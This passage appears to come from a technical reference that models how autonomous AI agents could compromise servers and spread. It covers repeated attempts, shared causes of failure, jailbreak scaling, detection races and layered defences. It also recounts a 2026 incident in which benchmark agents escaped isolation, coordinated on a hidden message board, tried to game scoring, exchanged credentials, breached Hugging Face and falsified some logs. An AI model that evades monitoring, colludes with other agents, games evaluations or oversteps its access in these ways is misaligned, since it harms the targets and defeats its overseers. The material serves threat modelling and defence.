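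The assumption that every execution succeeds matters a great deal here, because failed executions also add to the attacker's cost. If half the executions failed, six successes would take 12 executions on average and cost at least 20.3 units on the escalating path, instead of 2.75. The time to switch would then come after about three successes. Fruböse and Hetzel suggest treating the number of successes as random, but leave this to future work.

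The defender in the model does not react either. In the patient-record case, the stolen card opens the 1,300th record as easily as the first. A fake app aimed at insured persons costs one unit plus 0.1 per victim, so its yield approaches but never reaches ten records per unit of cost. If practices noticed the theft and blocked the card after fewer than 20 records, the attack through the provider would also yield fewer than ten records per unit, and the app would be the better choice for a large enough campaign.

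## Attempts that fail for the same reason

The leaf for the software flaw in the server example has probability 0.10. This could mean that every server has the flaw and the exploit works one time in ten, or that only one server in ten has the flaw and the exploit always works there. The tree is the same either way, including the 0.029 at its root. But an agent whose exploit has just failed should try it again only in the first case. The formula for repeated attempts, 1 − (1 − p)^N, assumes the first case.

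Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, points out that in today's large automated attacks, such as those by worms (programs that spread by themselves) and botnets (networks of hijacked computers), the attempts against a given target typically all fail or all succeed. They repeat one technique, so a defence that stops it once will usually stop it every time. This is somewhat less true of attacks that flood a site with traffic, which only have to overwhelm it. Lohn thinks AI could make each attempt different, so his equations for layered defences treat attempts as independent.

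Copies of a language model vary their attempts more than a worm does, because the model's output is partly random. But the copies share the same weights, so they have the same gaps in knowledge and tend to favour the same methods. They also attack the same server, and if it has no usable flaw, every attempt fails, however much the attempts vary. Each of these is a shared cause of failure, meaning a property of the target, the defence or the model that makes many attempts fail together.

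### Common-cause failure

Reliability engineers have the same problem with backup equipment. Suppose a pump fails to start one time in 100, so a power plant installs a second one. If the pumps fail independently, both fail one time in 10,000. But they may have the same manufacturing defect, or the same technician may have serviced both badly. When a shared cause like this makes both pumps fail, engineers call it a common-cause failure. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, looks for groups of components with a high potential for common-cause failure. The components in these groups usually have the same purpose, manufacturer, maintenance or environment.

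A simple correction, the beta-factor model, attributes a fixed share of failures to shared causes. If 10% of each pump's failures also disable the other pump, both fail with probability 0.001 + 0.009², or 0.00108, almost 11 times the probability for independent pumps. A third pump would hardly help, because the shared cause would disable it too.

An attacker's repeated attempts are like backup pumps, in that only one has to work. They can be dependent even if no attempt affects another. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, studied this for programs that separate teams write to the same specification. Some inputs are harder than others for every team. If θ is the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on a given input, two programs both fail with probability

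(average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the result for programs that fail independently, and the variance corrects for dependence. For attempts on a server, θ is 1 − p, the chance that one attempt fails. The more p varies from server to server, the more often two attempts on the same server both fail.

### Three cases with the same average

Three invented cases show how much this matters. In each, the average chance of success per attempt is 0.029, and attempts on the same server are independent given that server's p.

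- In the equal case, p is 0.029 on every server.
- In the beta case, p varies between servers according to the distribution Beta(0.1, 3.35), whose mean is 0.1/3.45. Most servers are very hard: 59% have a p below one in 1,000, while 9% have a p above one in ten.
- In the one-in-ten case, p is 0.29 on one server in ten and zero on the rest.

The agent picks one server at random and attacks only that one. To get the chance that all N attempts fail, average (1 − p)^N over the servers. For a distribution Beta(a, b) the average is a product:

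P(all N fail) = b/(a + b) × (b + 1)/(a + b + 1) × … × (b + N − 1)/(a + b + N − 1)

| Attempts on one server | Equal case | Beta case | One-in-ten case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| 10 | 25.5% | 13.8% | 9.7% |
| 100 | 94.7% | 30.0% | 10.0% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 44.2% | 10.0% |

The agent needs 102 attempts to reach 95% in the equal case and about 30 trillion in the beta case, and it can never reach 95% in the one-in-ten case.

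For a given average, the equal case always has the highest chance of at least one success. If p varies, many attempts are wasted on servers where success is almost impossible or where an earlier attempt has already worked. The average number of successes in 100 attempts is 2.9 in all three cases, but in the one-in-ten case, one server in ten has 29 successes and the others have none. Shared causes therefore make a first success less likely, but they don't reduce the average damage if every success does the same harm.

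Variation in p alone does not lower the chance of success very much. If p were spread evenly between 0 and 0.058, the average would again be 0.029, and 100 attempts would succeed with probability 83%. The chance is much lower in the beta case because so many of its servers have a p close to zero.

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, measured how much AI agents' success rates vary between tasks. They ran agents up to 64 times on each question and calculated the share of the variance in results that came from differences between questions rather than between runs on the same question. This share is zero in the equal case, 0.22 in the beta case and 0.27 in the one-in-ten case. The measured share ranged from 0.304 to 0.774 on GAIA, a benchmark whose questions often require tools such as web search, and from 0.496 to 0.712 on FRAMES, which tests research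 across several documents.

The result closest to the server example is GPT-4o's on GAIA's 26 hardest questions, where it answered correctly in 6.6% of runs and the share was 0.304. With that share, a beta distribution and an average of 0.029, at least one of 100 attempts on a server would succeed with probability 24%. Answering questions is different from attacking servers, but the beta case does not look extreme. The share alone does not determine the chance of success over many attempts. It is almost the same in the beta case and the one-in-ten case, yet the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 30% in the beta case and 10% in the one-in-ten case.

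### Learning from failure when to move on

Each failure is also evidence about the server. In the beta case, after n failures the chance that the next attempt works is

a / (a + b + n) = 0.1 / (3.45 + n)

The chance that the next attempt succeeds is 0.0074 after ten failures and 0.00097, or about one in 1,000, after 100. In the one-in-ten case it is about 0.001 after ten failures and practically zero after 100. In the equal case it stays at 0.029. The chance falls in the first two cases because a long run of failures means that the agent is probably facing one of the hard servers, not because it has become worse at attacking.

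This changes when an attacker that weighs costs against gains stops trying. At $20 per attempt, a lasting copy has to be worth about $690 to justify an attempt, and that threshold stays the same after failures only in the equal case. In the beta case, it rises to over $20,000 after 100 failures.

The agent would usually do better to try another server. In the beta case, after one failure, the next attempt has a 0.022 chance of success on the same server and 0.029 on a new one. If changing servers takes no effort, the agent should change after every failure. If finding a new server takes as much effort as ten attempts, the best policy is to move on after 11 failures. The agent then uses the equivalent of 139 attempts on average before it succeeds, compared with 379 if it changes servers after every failure.

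### New targets and old blind spots

If the agent makes one attempt on each of 100 separately drawn servers, its chance of at least one success is 94.7% in all three cases. A first attempt on a random server fails with probability 0.971 however p is distributed, and the outcomes on different servers are independent. The servers must be drawn separately because 100 machines with identical software and settings may all have the flaw or all lack it, in which case the agent is in effect attacking one server 100 times.

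Trying new servers doesn't help either if the shared cause of failure is in the model. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a one in ten chance that the model can carry out such an attack. If it can, each attempt succeeds with probability 0.29 on any server. Otherwise, every attempt fails. The average probability of success per attempt is again 0.029, but the probability that at least one of 100 attempts on 100 servers succeeds is now 10%, the same as for 100 attempts on one server in the earlier one-in-ten case.

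A milder blind spot still limits the chance of success. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the model can't do one of the necessary steps on any server, and that otherwise each attempt works with probability 0.036, which keeps the average at 0.029. One attempt on each of 100 servers then has a 78% chance of producing at least one success, and adding more servers can't raise that above 80%.

A test that reports only an average of 0.029 can't distinguish these situations. Evaluators can see whether successes cluster on certain servers by making many attempts on each of several. To find out whether the remaining failures come from the model or the servers, they also have to try a different model.

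### Do language models make the same mistakes?

A model can repeat the same error across many attempts. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed the work of 53 participants in a graduate course who each drew 50 answers per question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. On 28% of the questions in GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, at least 80% of the full-size model's answers agreed and were wrong for every participant who tried the question. The participants wrote their own prompts, so the errors persisted across different wordings. Some of these apparent errors may be due to mistakes in the answer key.

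Retries could still help on some of those questions. Up to 20% of the answers could be right, and at 20% per try, ten tries give an 89% chance of at least one success. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) uses a stricter test, in which an error counts as self-consistent only if 15 further samples all repeat it. Even then, a model with a 10% chance of getting the question right would give 15 wrong answers in a row about one time in five. A 10% success rate is much better than zero for an attacker that can see when an attempt has worked, but these tests don't separate the two.

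An attacker could also switch to another model, but *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that different models often make the same mistakes. The paper compared the answers of 71 models on one leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second. Random wrong answers would match 33% and 13% of the time, respectively. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

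These percentages don't show how often both models fail, which is what matters to an attacker. Two failed attacks are equally useless whether or not they fail in the same way. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) uses a measure that reflects both how often two models fail together and whether they fail in the same way. It is zero if the models share wrong answers no more often than by chance, and one if they share them as often as possible. Tieman and Markou tested 38 models on ten benchmarks and used a compression program to judge how much structure the models' texts had in common. The most similar pairs averaged 0.167 on the failure measure and the least similar 0.086, so choosing a less similar model may halve the shared errors but doesn't eliminate them.

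A legal benchmark suggests that an attacker could still gain a good deal from using several models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%. Yet at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, so some other model was right on over 80% of the questions the best model got wrong. An attacker could make more use of those right answers than a majority vote does, because an attacker can often see which attempt worked. Lucky guesses probably account for part of the 98.4%, and guessing helps much less in attacking a server than on a multiple-choice test.

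### Why average failure falls so slowly

Schaeffer and colleagues found that the failure rate on each problem or prompt fell exponentially with the number of attempts, N, but the average failure rate fell only roughly as a power law, a constant times N^−b. They proved that the average follows a power law with exponent b for large N if the density of single-attempt success probabilities p across problems is proportional to p^(b−1) near zero. Under mild conditions, the converse also holds.

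This is because, after N attempts, most of the unsolved problems are those with a p below about 1/N. With such a density, their share of all problems is proportional to N^−b. Each problem's chance of remaining unsolved falls exponentially with N, but at any N there are some problems for which it has barely begun to fall.

For a Beta(a, b) distribution, the exponent is a, which is 0.1 in the server example. Making ten times as many attempts therefore multiplies the chance of failure by 10^−0.1, or 0.79, so the chance falls only from 70% at 100 attempts to 56% at 1,000. If p is instead spread evenly from zero upward, the exponent is 1, and ten times as many attempts cut the chance of failure by 90%.

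The power law disappears if no problem has a p near zero. Llama 3 8B Instruct, one of the models that Schaeffer and colleagues examined, complied with every prompt within the available number of attempts, and its average failure rate fell faster than a power law. If p is exactly zero for some problems, as on nine servers in ten in the one-in-ten case, the average failure rate levels off above zero.

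To forecast the effect of many attempts, an evaluator therefore needs to know how many targets have a very low p. Schaeffer and colleagues estimated this by fitting a distribution to the success rates of individual problems, accounting for those with no successes. On simulated data, this method's error in the exponent was about a tenth of the error from fitting a line to the average failure rate.

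### The dispute over very large numbers of attempts

Researchers disagree about whether the power law continues when N is very large. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, argue that it can give way to an exponential. They studied how often models with 3 to 70 billion parameters complied with harmful requests, and derived a formula for the average failure rate at large N:

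failure rate ≈ C × N^−ν × e^(−μN)

Here ν corresponds to the earlier exponent b, C is a constant, and μ depends on the hardest prompts. If some prompts have a success probability arbitrarily close to zero, μ is zero and only the power law remains. If every prompt's success probability is at least some positive minimum, μ is positive and the exponential eventually dominates. With a minimum of 0.001, the exponential factor is 0.90 after 100 attempts, 0.37 after 1,000 and 0.00005 after 10,000. In experiments, Halder and colleagues saw power laws for weak attacks and exponential decline for strong attacks on the less capable models.

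*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) disputes both the fixed power law and this explanation of the exponential. Biroli tried each of 400 prompts up to 10,000 times and found that the exponent kept rising, from about 0.1 at two attempts to over 2 between 100 and 1,000 attempts. His statistical model assumes that the distribution of success probabilities is close to log-normal, with fewer nearly impossible cases than a beta distribution. He fitted it to 300 answers to each of 100 variants of each prompt. For two language models, it then predicted the failure rates at up to 10,000 variants, with one answer each, to within a factor of about 1.2. Predictions from a beta distribution were off by factors of about 1.7 and 1.9.

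Biroli thinks the exponential decline can result from the limited number of prompts. In any finite list, one prompt is the hardest. Once an attempt on each of the others has almost certainly succeeded, the average failure rate is that prompt's failure rate divided by the number of prompts, which falls exponentially. When Biroli repeated the analysis on random subsets of his prompts, the exponential decline began later for larger subsets, as this explanation predicts.

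But his experiments don't rule out the account of Halder and colleagues. They cover only attempts that an attacker generates in the same way each time, without learning from earlier ones, and he didn't test the kinds of strong attack for which Halder and colleagues reported exponential decline. He used models with at most 9 billion parameters and relied on other models to judge the results. For one of the models he tested, human reviewers agreed with only 14% of the successes his main judge counted. His predictions also held up with a stricter judge, which the reviewers agreed with 79% of the time, so the shape of the curve is better supported than its level.

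With the stricter labels, no attempt succeeded on up to 43 of the 400 prompts. No finite number of failures can show whether success is impossible or only very unlikely, and the difference matters a lot when N is large. After 100 failures on one server, the beta case gives a 6.6% chance of success in the next 100 attempts and a 60% chance in the next million. In the one-in-ten case, both chances are practically zero.

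## Detection and learning during a campaign

Even if a server has a usable flaw, an agent may not get enough tries to exploit it. Each failed try can leave a trace, such as a crashed program or a rejected login, and the defender may notice it and end the campaign. The analyst therefore can't set the number of tries in advance, because it depends on how long the agent goes unnoticed.

### A race at every stage

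Suppose that each try at a stage succeeds with probability p. A failed try alerts the defender with probability d, and otherwise the agent can try again. Let W be the chance that the agent passes the stage before the defender notices. Either the first try works, or it fails unnoticed and the agent is back where it was:

W = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)W

Solving for W gives

W = p / (p + d − pd)

With saved progress, the chance of completing the path is the product of the W values for all its stages. In the server example with d = 0.1, W is 0.629 for access, 0.909 for starting the model and 0.870 for surviving the restart, so the overall chance is 0.497. If the agent has to start over after each failure, the whole path acts as a single stage with p = 0.029.

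| Chance that the defender detects a failed try | Success with saved progress | Success with restarts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.029 | 0.029 |
| 0.5 | 0.096 | 0.056 |
| 0.1 | 0.497 | 0.230 |
| 0.02 | 0.851 | 0.599 |

The static tree's 0.029 therefore applies when every failure ends the campaign. The agent's skill is the same in every row, and only the defender's alertness changes.

The formula assumes that a successful try never alerts the defender. If successes are as noticeable as failures, each stage gets an extra factor of 1 − d, and the probability of success falls from 0.497 to 0.363. The formula also assumes that p stays the same however often the agent has failed. This is false in the earlier one-in-ten case, where most servers are invulnerable, so an agent with restarts and d = 0.1 succeeds with probability 0.080 instead of 0.230.

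The value of d matters a great deal, and people disagree about how AI will change it. Maschmeyer (2026), in *The AI Revolution in Cyber Conflict*, expects AI to favour defenders because it is good at detection but struggles with deception. Lawfare's *Fighting AI Cyberattacks Starts with Knowing They’re Happening* (2026) is less reassuring. It discusses a campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, in which Chinese attackers used its model Claude against 30 companies and government agencies. According to the article, Anthropic caught them only because they used its own platform, where its teams watch for abuse. A rogue agent on hardware that its developer doesn't control would avoid this monitoring, so estimates of d based on cases like this one may be too high.

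### How many layers are enough?

In *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, Lohn asks how many layers of defence are needed to withstand a very large number of attacks. Two of his models come from *Defense in Depth* (Lohn, 2019).

In the first, which he calls a blockade, an attacker has to pass all n layers in the same attempt. If each layer fails to stop the attacker with probability p, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is

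1 − (1 − p^n)^N

Lohn uses the formula for repeated attempts, with p^n as the chance that one attempt succeeds, where p is the chance that a layer fails and n is the number of layers. In his example, each layer fails 43% of the time, and ten layers keep the chance of a breach at about 0.1% against five attempts. By his formula, 25 layers would keep it at about that level against a million attempts, and 41 layers against a trillion. Each added layer multiplies the number of attempts the defence can withstand by 1/0.43, or about 2.3. Lohn therefore claims that small increases in the number of layers can offset exponential increases in the number of attacks.

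Fifteen more layers is still a lot for a real organisation, and Lohn acknowledges that layers cost money, slow down work and annoy users. Layers may also share weaknesses. His 2019 paper represents this with a factor f, so that each layer after the first multiplies the attacker's chance of success by fp instead of p. With f = 1.5, offsetting an increase from five attempts to a million takes 28 more layers instead of 15.

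In the second model, a delay strategy, attackers can break every layer, but each layer takes them a time τ, during which the defender detects attackers at a constant rate λ. An attacker breaks all n layers unnoticed with probability e^(−λτn), which replaces p^n in the blockade formula. If detection takes as long on average as breaking one layer (λτ = 1), keeping the chance of a breach at or below 0.1% requires 21 layers against a million attacks and 35 against a trillion.

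If AI speeds up attackers and defenders equally, λτ stays the same. Attackers can launch more attacks in the same time, but a few extra layers compensate for that. The defender is much worse off if only the attackers get faster. When they double their speed, λτ halves, and the defender needs twice as many layers. If the defender stayed at 21 layers, each attack would become about 36,000 times as likely to get through.

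Lohn is unsure how much AI will change the relative speeds. Network scans are already automatic, and attackers who use phishing have to wait for people to respond. Defenders can cause delays by locking accounts temporarily or requiring a person to approve risky actions.

### Attackers who keep each layer they break

Lohn's third model is close to the race. Once an attacker has broken a layer, it stays broken for that attacker until the defender discovers the campaign. The attacker fails (1 − p)/p times on average before it breaks a layer, and each failure goes unnoticed with probability 1 − d. Lohn calculates the chance that at least one of N attackers breaks all n layers as

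1 − (1 − (1 − d)^(n(1 − p)/p))^N

In Lohn's main example, 100,000 attackers face 15 layers. Each attempt to pass a layer has a 5% chance of success (p = 0.05), and each failure has a 5% chance of being detected (d = 0.05). An attacker fails 19 times per layer on average, or 285 times across all 15. The chance that all 285 failures go undetected is 0.95^285, about one in 2.2 million. The chance that at least one of the 100,000 attackers breaches the system is 4.4%, which Lohn reports as less than 5%.

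But this assumes that every attacker fails exactly the average number of times. The number of failures actually varies a lot, and attackers that happen to fail less often are more likely to get through. In the extreme case d = 1, Lohn's formula gives no chance of a breach because no attacker survives a failure, yet an attacker can still pass every layer on its first try. In the server example, the probability of this is 0.029, the same as in the static tree.

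The following correction is this reference's own calculation. Averaging over the random number of failures gives the race formula, so an attacker gets through all n layers with probability

(p / (p + d − pd))^n

In Lohn's example, an attacker's chance of getting through one layer is 0.513, while using the average number of failures gives 0.377. Over 15 layers, the difference grows to a factor of 100. An attacker's chance of getting through all 15 is about one in 22,000, so an average of 4.5 of the 100,000 attackers succeed, and the chance of at least one breach is 98.8%. Successful attackers fail 139 times on average, about half the number used in the formula.

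| Defence against 100,000 attackers | Chance of a breach, Lohn's formula | Chance of a breach, exact formula |
|---|---|---|
| 15 layers, p = d = 0.05 | 4.4% | 98.8% |
| 22 layers | 0.005% | 4.1% |
| 30 layers | 0.000002% | 0.02% |
| 15 layers, d doubled to 0.1 | 0.000001% | 1.2% |
| 15 layers, p halved to 0.025 | 0.000001% | 0.9% |

Bringing the risk back below 5% takes 22 layers. The result holds whether or not the defender can also detect successful tries. If the defender can, the chance of a breach with 15 layers is 87%, compared with 2.1% when every attacker makes exactly the average number of tries.

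Lohn's claim about the number of layers still holds after the correction: defending against ten times as many attackers takes 3.4 more layers by the exact formula and 2.4 by his. But the margin of safety in his example no longer holds, nor does his conclusion that doubling the number of layers, the detection rate or the average number of tries per layer has about the same effect. Doubling the layers helps most, because an attacker that breaks a layer on an early try faces little risk of detection there but has to be lucky again at every additional layer.

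WEIS, a workshop on the economics of information security, accepted the paper for 2026, and the 12 May 2026 version still contains the same formula and example.

The logarithmic relation also requires each attacker to break the layers itself. Lohn's 2019 paper includes a model without this condition, in which attackers keep breaking layers and the defender keeps repairing them. If one attacker needs a day to find and break a layer, and the defender needs ten days to find and repair it, about ten layers are broken at any time, so by Lohn's rule the defender needs more than ten. Ten attackers working on the same layers would raise that to more than 100. Because the number of layers needed grows in proportion to the number of attackers, Lohn calls this game of "whack-a-mole" untenable for organisations that face many threats.

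Even the figure for one attacker is too optimistic, because it again relies on averages. If the attacker breaks layers at random moments, an 11-layer defence would have no working layers about 16% of the time.

In the later paper, Lohn assumes that attackers don't share what they have broken, because the defender might listen in and repair it. Copies of the same agent may have less reason to keep this from each other. Lohn has also sounded less confident about layered defence. He warned in an op-ed that it is breaking down against adaptive attackers operating at large scale, according to *Anthropic’s AI Attack Threatens the Strategy at the Foundation of Cybersecurity* (2025), a summary by CSET, the research centre where he works.

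### What an attacker learns about the target

An attacker that learns from a failure has a better chance on its next try. In the server example, suppose the probability of success at a stage doubles after every failure until it reaches one. The chance of completing the path then rises from 49.7% to 74.1% if d = 0.1, and from 9.6% to 19.5% if d = 0.5. It stays at 2.9% if d = 1, because the agent never gets a second try.

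Lohn briefly considers an extreme case in which each layer stops the attacker's first try but not the second, so the attacker needs 2n tries to get through n layers. Lohn doesn't include detection in this case. If the defender detects each failure with probability d, an attacker gets through unnoticed with probability (1 − d)^n, because it fails once per layer. With 15 layers and d = 0.05, 46% of attackers would succeed. To keep the chance of any breach by 100,000 attackers below 5%, the defender would need 283 layers at the same detection rate, or would have to detect about 62% of failures with 15 layers. The number of layers needed still grows logarithmically with the number of attackers, but at d = 0.05 ten times as many attackers would require 45 more layers.

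Real attackers presumably learn less than this. In *SIR*, Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much an automated attacker gained from its failures when it tried to manipulate AI agents that operate computers. The attacker had up to ten attempts at each of 50 cases, with or without feedback from failed attempts.

| Target | Successful cases without feedback | Successful cases with feedback |
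|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17 of 50 | 27 of 50 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 of 50 | 12 of 50 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4 of 50 | 14 of 50 |

The limit on attempts was the same with and without feedback, so the gain comes from learning. Its size is uncertain because there were only 50 cases. For Claude Opus 4.8, the 95% confidence intervals are roughly 4–21% without feedback and 14–37% with it.

When the attacker with feedback eventually succeeded, it needed 1.2 to 3.2 attempts on average, depending on the target. These averages would have been around five if all cases had been equally hard and nothing had changed between attempts. Two likely reasons for the difference are that some cases were much easier than others and that the attacker could use lessons from earlier cases on its first attempt at a new one. In a separate test on 50 new cases, with one attempt each and no further learning,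 the accumulated lessons raised the success rate from 28% to 48% for Claude Opus 4.6, from 12% to 20% for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 6% to 26% for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

These numbers don't apply directly to the server example. The attacker saw what the target did and any reasoning the target returned, whereas a server's response doesn't normally show why an attack failed. The attacker also didn't have to succeed before being stopped, because a failed attempt never ended the campaign. A defender who stopped the attacker after the first or second failure would have prevented some of the later successes and given it less to learn from.

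An attacker can also use what it learns about the target to decide when to change its route. For example, if an agent discovers that a server doesn't have the software flaw, it can look for a working credential instead of risking detection with more useless exploits. In *Security Games with Layered Defenses*, Ling, Černý and colleagues study attackers that can switch between paths while the strength of the defences along them changes.

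### What an attacker learns about the detector

An attacker can also learn which actions raise an alarm. This lowers d, even if p stays the same. If the agent in the server example learned to reduce d from 0.1 to 0.02 before it started, its chance of success would rise from 49.7% to 85.1%. It may have to work more slowly to do this, and Lohn notes that attackers often choose to act slowly for this reason.

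During a campaign, the agent gets mostly indirect evidence about the detector, because being caught ends the campaign. Suppose it starts out considering d = 0.1 and d = 0.02 equally likely. After ten failures without any reaction, it should assign a 70% probability to d = 0.02. To learn from being caught, it would have to return later or pass the information to another copy.

The defender can make this evidence unreliable by delaying its reaction. HUMAN Security, a company that sells protection against bots, counts slow feedback among its advantages because adversaries don't find out soon enough that it has caught them. An agent that sees no reaction after ten failures can't tell whether it has gone undetected or the defender is waiting. But waiting also gives the agent time for more tries, so it suits a business that can absorb some losses more than it suits the owner of a server where the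 agent needs only one success.

### What the defender learns

The defender can also learn from a campaign. Suppose the server's owner detects an agent and uses the logs to identify the software flaw. If the owner only removes the agent, the next campaign with d = 0.1 again has a 49.7% chance of success. If the owner also repairs the flaw, a new attacker can gain access only through the credential, and the chance of success falls to 27.3%.

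Lohn's model of attackers that keep broken layers includes only part of this benefit. In the model, the defender repairs everything the discovered attacker has broken, but the repair has no effect on other attackers. This makes the model too pessimistic about the defender's chances, because a repair can also stop others. For example, a new password locks out everyone who had found the old one.

Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, work out when repeated discovery and repair eventually leave an attacker with nothing to exploit. They study AI systems, for which an attack may be a prompt or a whole conversation. Their result requires three things: in every round, testing has at least some minimum chance ε of finding each remaining attack, the defender's repairs work, and later changes don't undo them. If there are M possible attacks, the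 chance that any are left after t rounds is at most

M × (1 − ε)^t

With 1,000 possible attacks and a 5% chance of finding each one per round, 194 rounds are enough for a 95% chance that none remain. With 10,000 attacks, 238 rounds are enough.

These conditions are hard to meet. A repair may block one malicious prompt but not a paraphrase of it, and Majumdar and Chavan point out that further training can weaken a model's earlier protections. The list of possible attacks may also keep growing, for example because the system accepts longer conversations. The defender can then eventually repair each attack but still have at least one unrepaired at every moment, which is enough for an attacker that keeps looking.

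More effort on both sides may still help the defender in the end. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) presents a simple model of cyberattacks through software flaws. When both sides invest more in this model, the attacker benefits while investment is low, but the defender benefits once it is high enough. This is plausibly because the defender eventually finds most of the flaws that an attacker could have used.

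A defender can do quite well by learning only from past attacks. In *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security*, Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues (2009) consider a defender that starts without knowing any of the system's weaknesses. After each attack, the defender moves part of its budget to the routes the attacker just used, which makes them more expensive to use again. The attacker knows how the defender has divided its budget and doesn't have to act rationally. Over enough rounds, the attacker's return on its spending is at most slightly higher than it would have been against the best fixed defence, even one designed with complete knowledge of the system.

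This result holds if the defender can move its budget freely and survive several attacks. The second condition is reasonable for a company that sometimes loses credit card numbers. It may not hold against a rogue agent, because the defender would learn how to stop the agent only after the agent had set up a lasting copy.

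## Many copies at once

Once an agent has set up a lasting copy of itself, both can look for the next server. If every success adds another copy, the population grows and makes more attempts per day. The copies can also share what they have learned. The root value of an attack tree doesn't account for this growth or sharing.

### More attempts per day

Suppose that M copies each make r attempts a day, that each attempt succeeds with probability p, and that the attempts are independent. After t days the population has made Mrt attempts, and the chance that all of them have failed is

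(1 − p)^(Mrt) ≈ e^(−Mrpt)

This curve falls exponentially at a rate of Mrp per day, so the average wait for a first success is 1/(Mrp) days. In other words, the population needs 1/p attempts on average and makes Mr of them a day.

In the server example, one copy that makes two attempts a day waits 17 days on average. Ten copies wait 1.7 days and 100 copies about four hours. About one wait in 20 is more than three times the average.

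The formula stops working when the wait it gives is shorter than a single attempt. If each attempt takes 12 hours and 100 copies start together, the first success can't come before 12 hours, though by then the chance of at least one is 94.7%. The formula also stops working if the copies share a blind spot, because adding copies then produces failures faster without making success more likely.

Extra copies help most when the defender reacts slowly. Suppose the first failure raises an alarm and the defender then needs three days to block the method on every server. In that time, one copy makes six attempts and has a 16% chance of success, while ten copies make 60 attempts and have an 83% chance. One copy would need 30 days to make 60 attempts, and the defender would have blocked the method by then.

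### Lessons passed between copies

When copies of an agent share what they learn, the first success comes only a little sooner, but later ones take far fewer tries. Suppose that 20 methods might work against a certain type of server, only one does, and ten copies each try one method an hour. If the copies don't communicate, each goes through the list in its own random order. The first copy to find the right method does so after 2.4 hours on average, but it takes an average of 105 tries in total for all ten to find it. If they divide the list instead, one copy finds the method after 1.5 hours on average, or 15 tries in total, and can tell the other nine.

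Sharing also makes failures more useful, so a population might sacrifice some copies to get information for the rest.

### The Hugging Face incident

Agents behaved this way in July 2026, when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test at OpenAI. The main independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

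OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents try to break into programs through a specified flaw. An estimated 30–40% of the targets can't be broken into that way. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but those with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, noticed traces of other agents in a shared software repository, and began to leave messages there.

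On the evening of 8 July, one agent started what became the main message board. Three hours after its first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files.

About half of the messages and files that Wijk and colleagues could classify contained information or ideas, and about a quarter were questions or requests. The agents also exchanged credentials and attack tools. The agent that started the board gave its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget, so the newcomer didn't have to repeat its work. The newcomer became a coordinator, and nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received assignments that traced back to it.

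Some agents gave up their own chance of success to help the others. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to run experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks. Other agents set up automatic messages to report back to the board after their runs had ended.

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of a search for clues about how OpenAI scored the test. On 10 July one agent found working credentials for Hugging Face, and early the next morning it found a way to extract data from the company's servers. A second agent reproduced the method and posted it on the board. The share of active agents taking part in the attack then rose from about 20% to over 90%. About 700 agents joined in all, and hardly any of them had to discover the method themselves.

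The agents also spread a mistake through the board. Within hours of the board's creation, they had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any of their tasks, but they believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained this way. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI used no such scorer, and the agents could have had perfect scores by submitting the answers. Instead, hundreds of them spent days trying to get around the supposed check. A false belief held by a whole population is a shared cause of failure, and here communication made it worse.

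Around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including the most important coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues think an external process probably killed them, because nothing suggested that so many budgets would run out together. Activity had already fallen sharply when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

OpenAI launched all of these agents, and they did not replicate when they broke into servers. The number of agents on the board rose partly because OpenAI started new batches on 10 and 11 July. The incident is therefore evidence about parallel attempts and sharing, but not about agents increasing their own numbers.

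A large population of agents can also expose its own activity. On 4 July, agents used the repository so heavily that it broke down, which led to a security investigation. OpenAI switched to a fresh installation, which erased an earlier message board, and restarted its experiments on 7 July. Agents were exchanging messages again by the next afternoon, so erasing the board gained the defender about a day.

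Wijk and colleagues list several limits of their investigation. They spent six days at OpenAI. The company set the period they could examine and could redact non-public information, although they report no redactions that mattered to their conclusions. They estimate that their transcripts cover a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified some of the recorded actions. The falsifications they found were small tests, but they can't rule out subtler ones.

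Wijk and colleagues also had too much material to read themselves, so they left much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. These agents made errors, and about 5% of the agents in the incident had run on the same model, so the researchers can't rule out that it misled them. They believe the agents in the incident achieved things together that even a very long-running single agent could not have. This seems plausible, but it is a judgement that doesn't rest on a comparison with agents that had no message board.

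### When a success adds a copy

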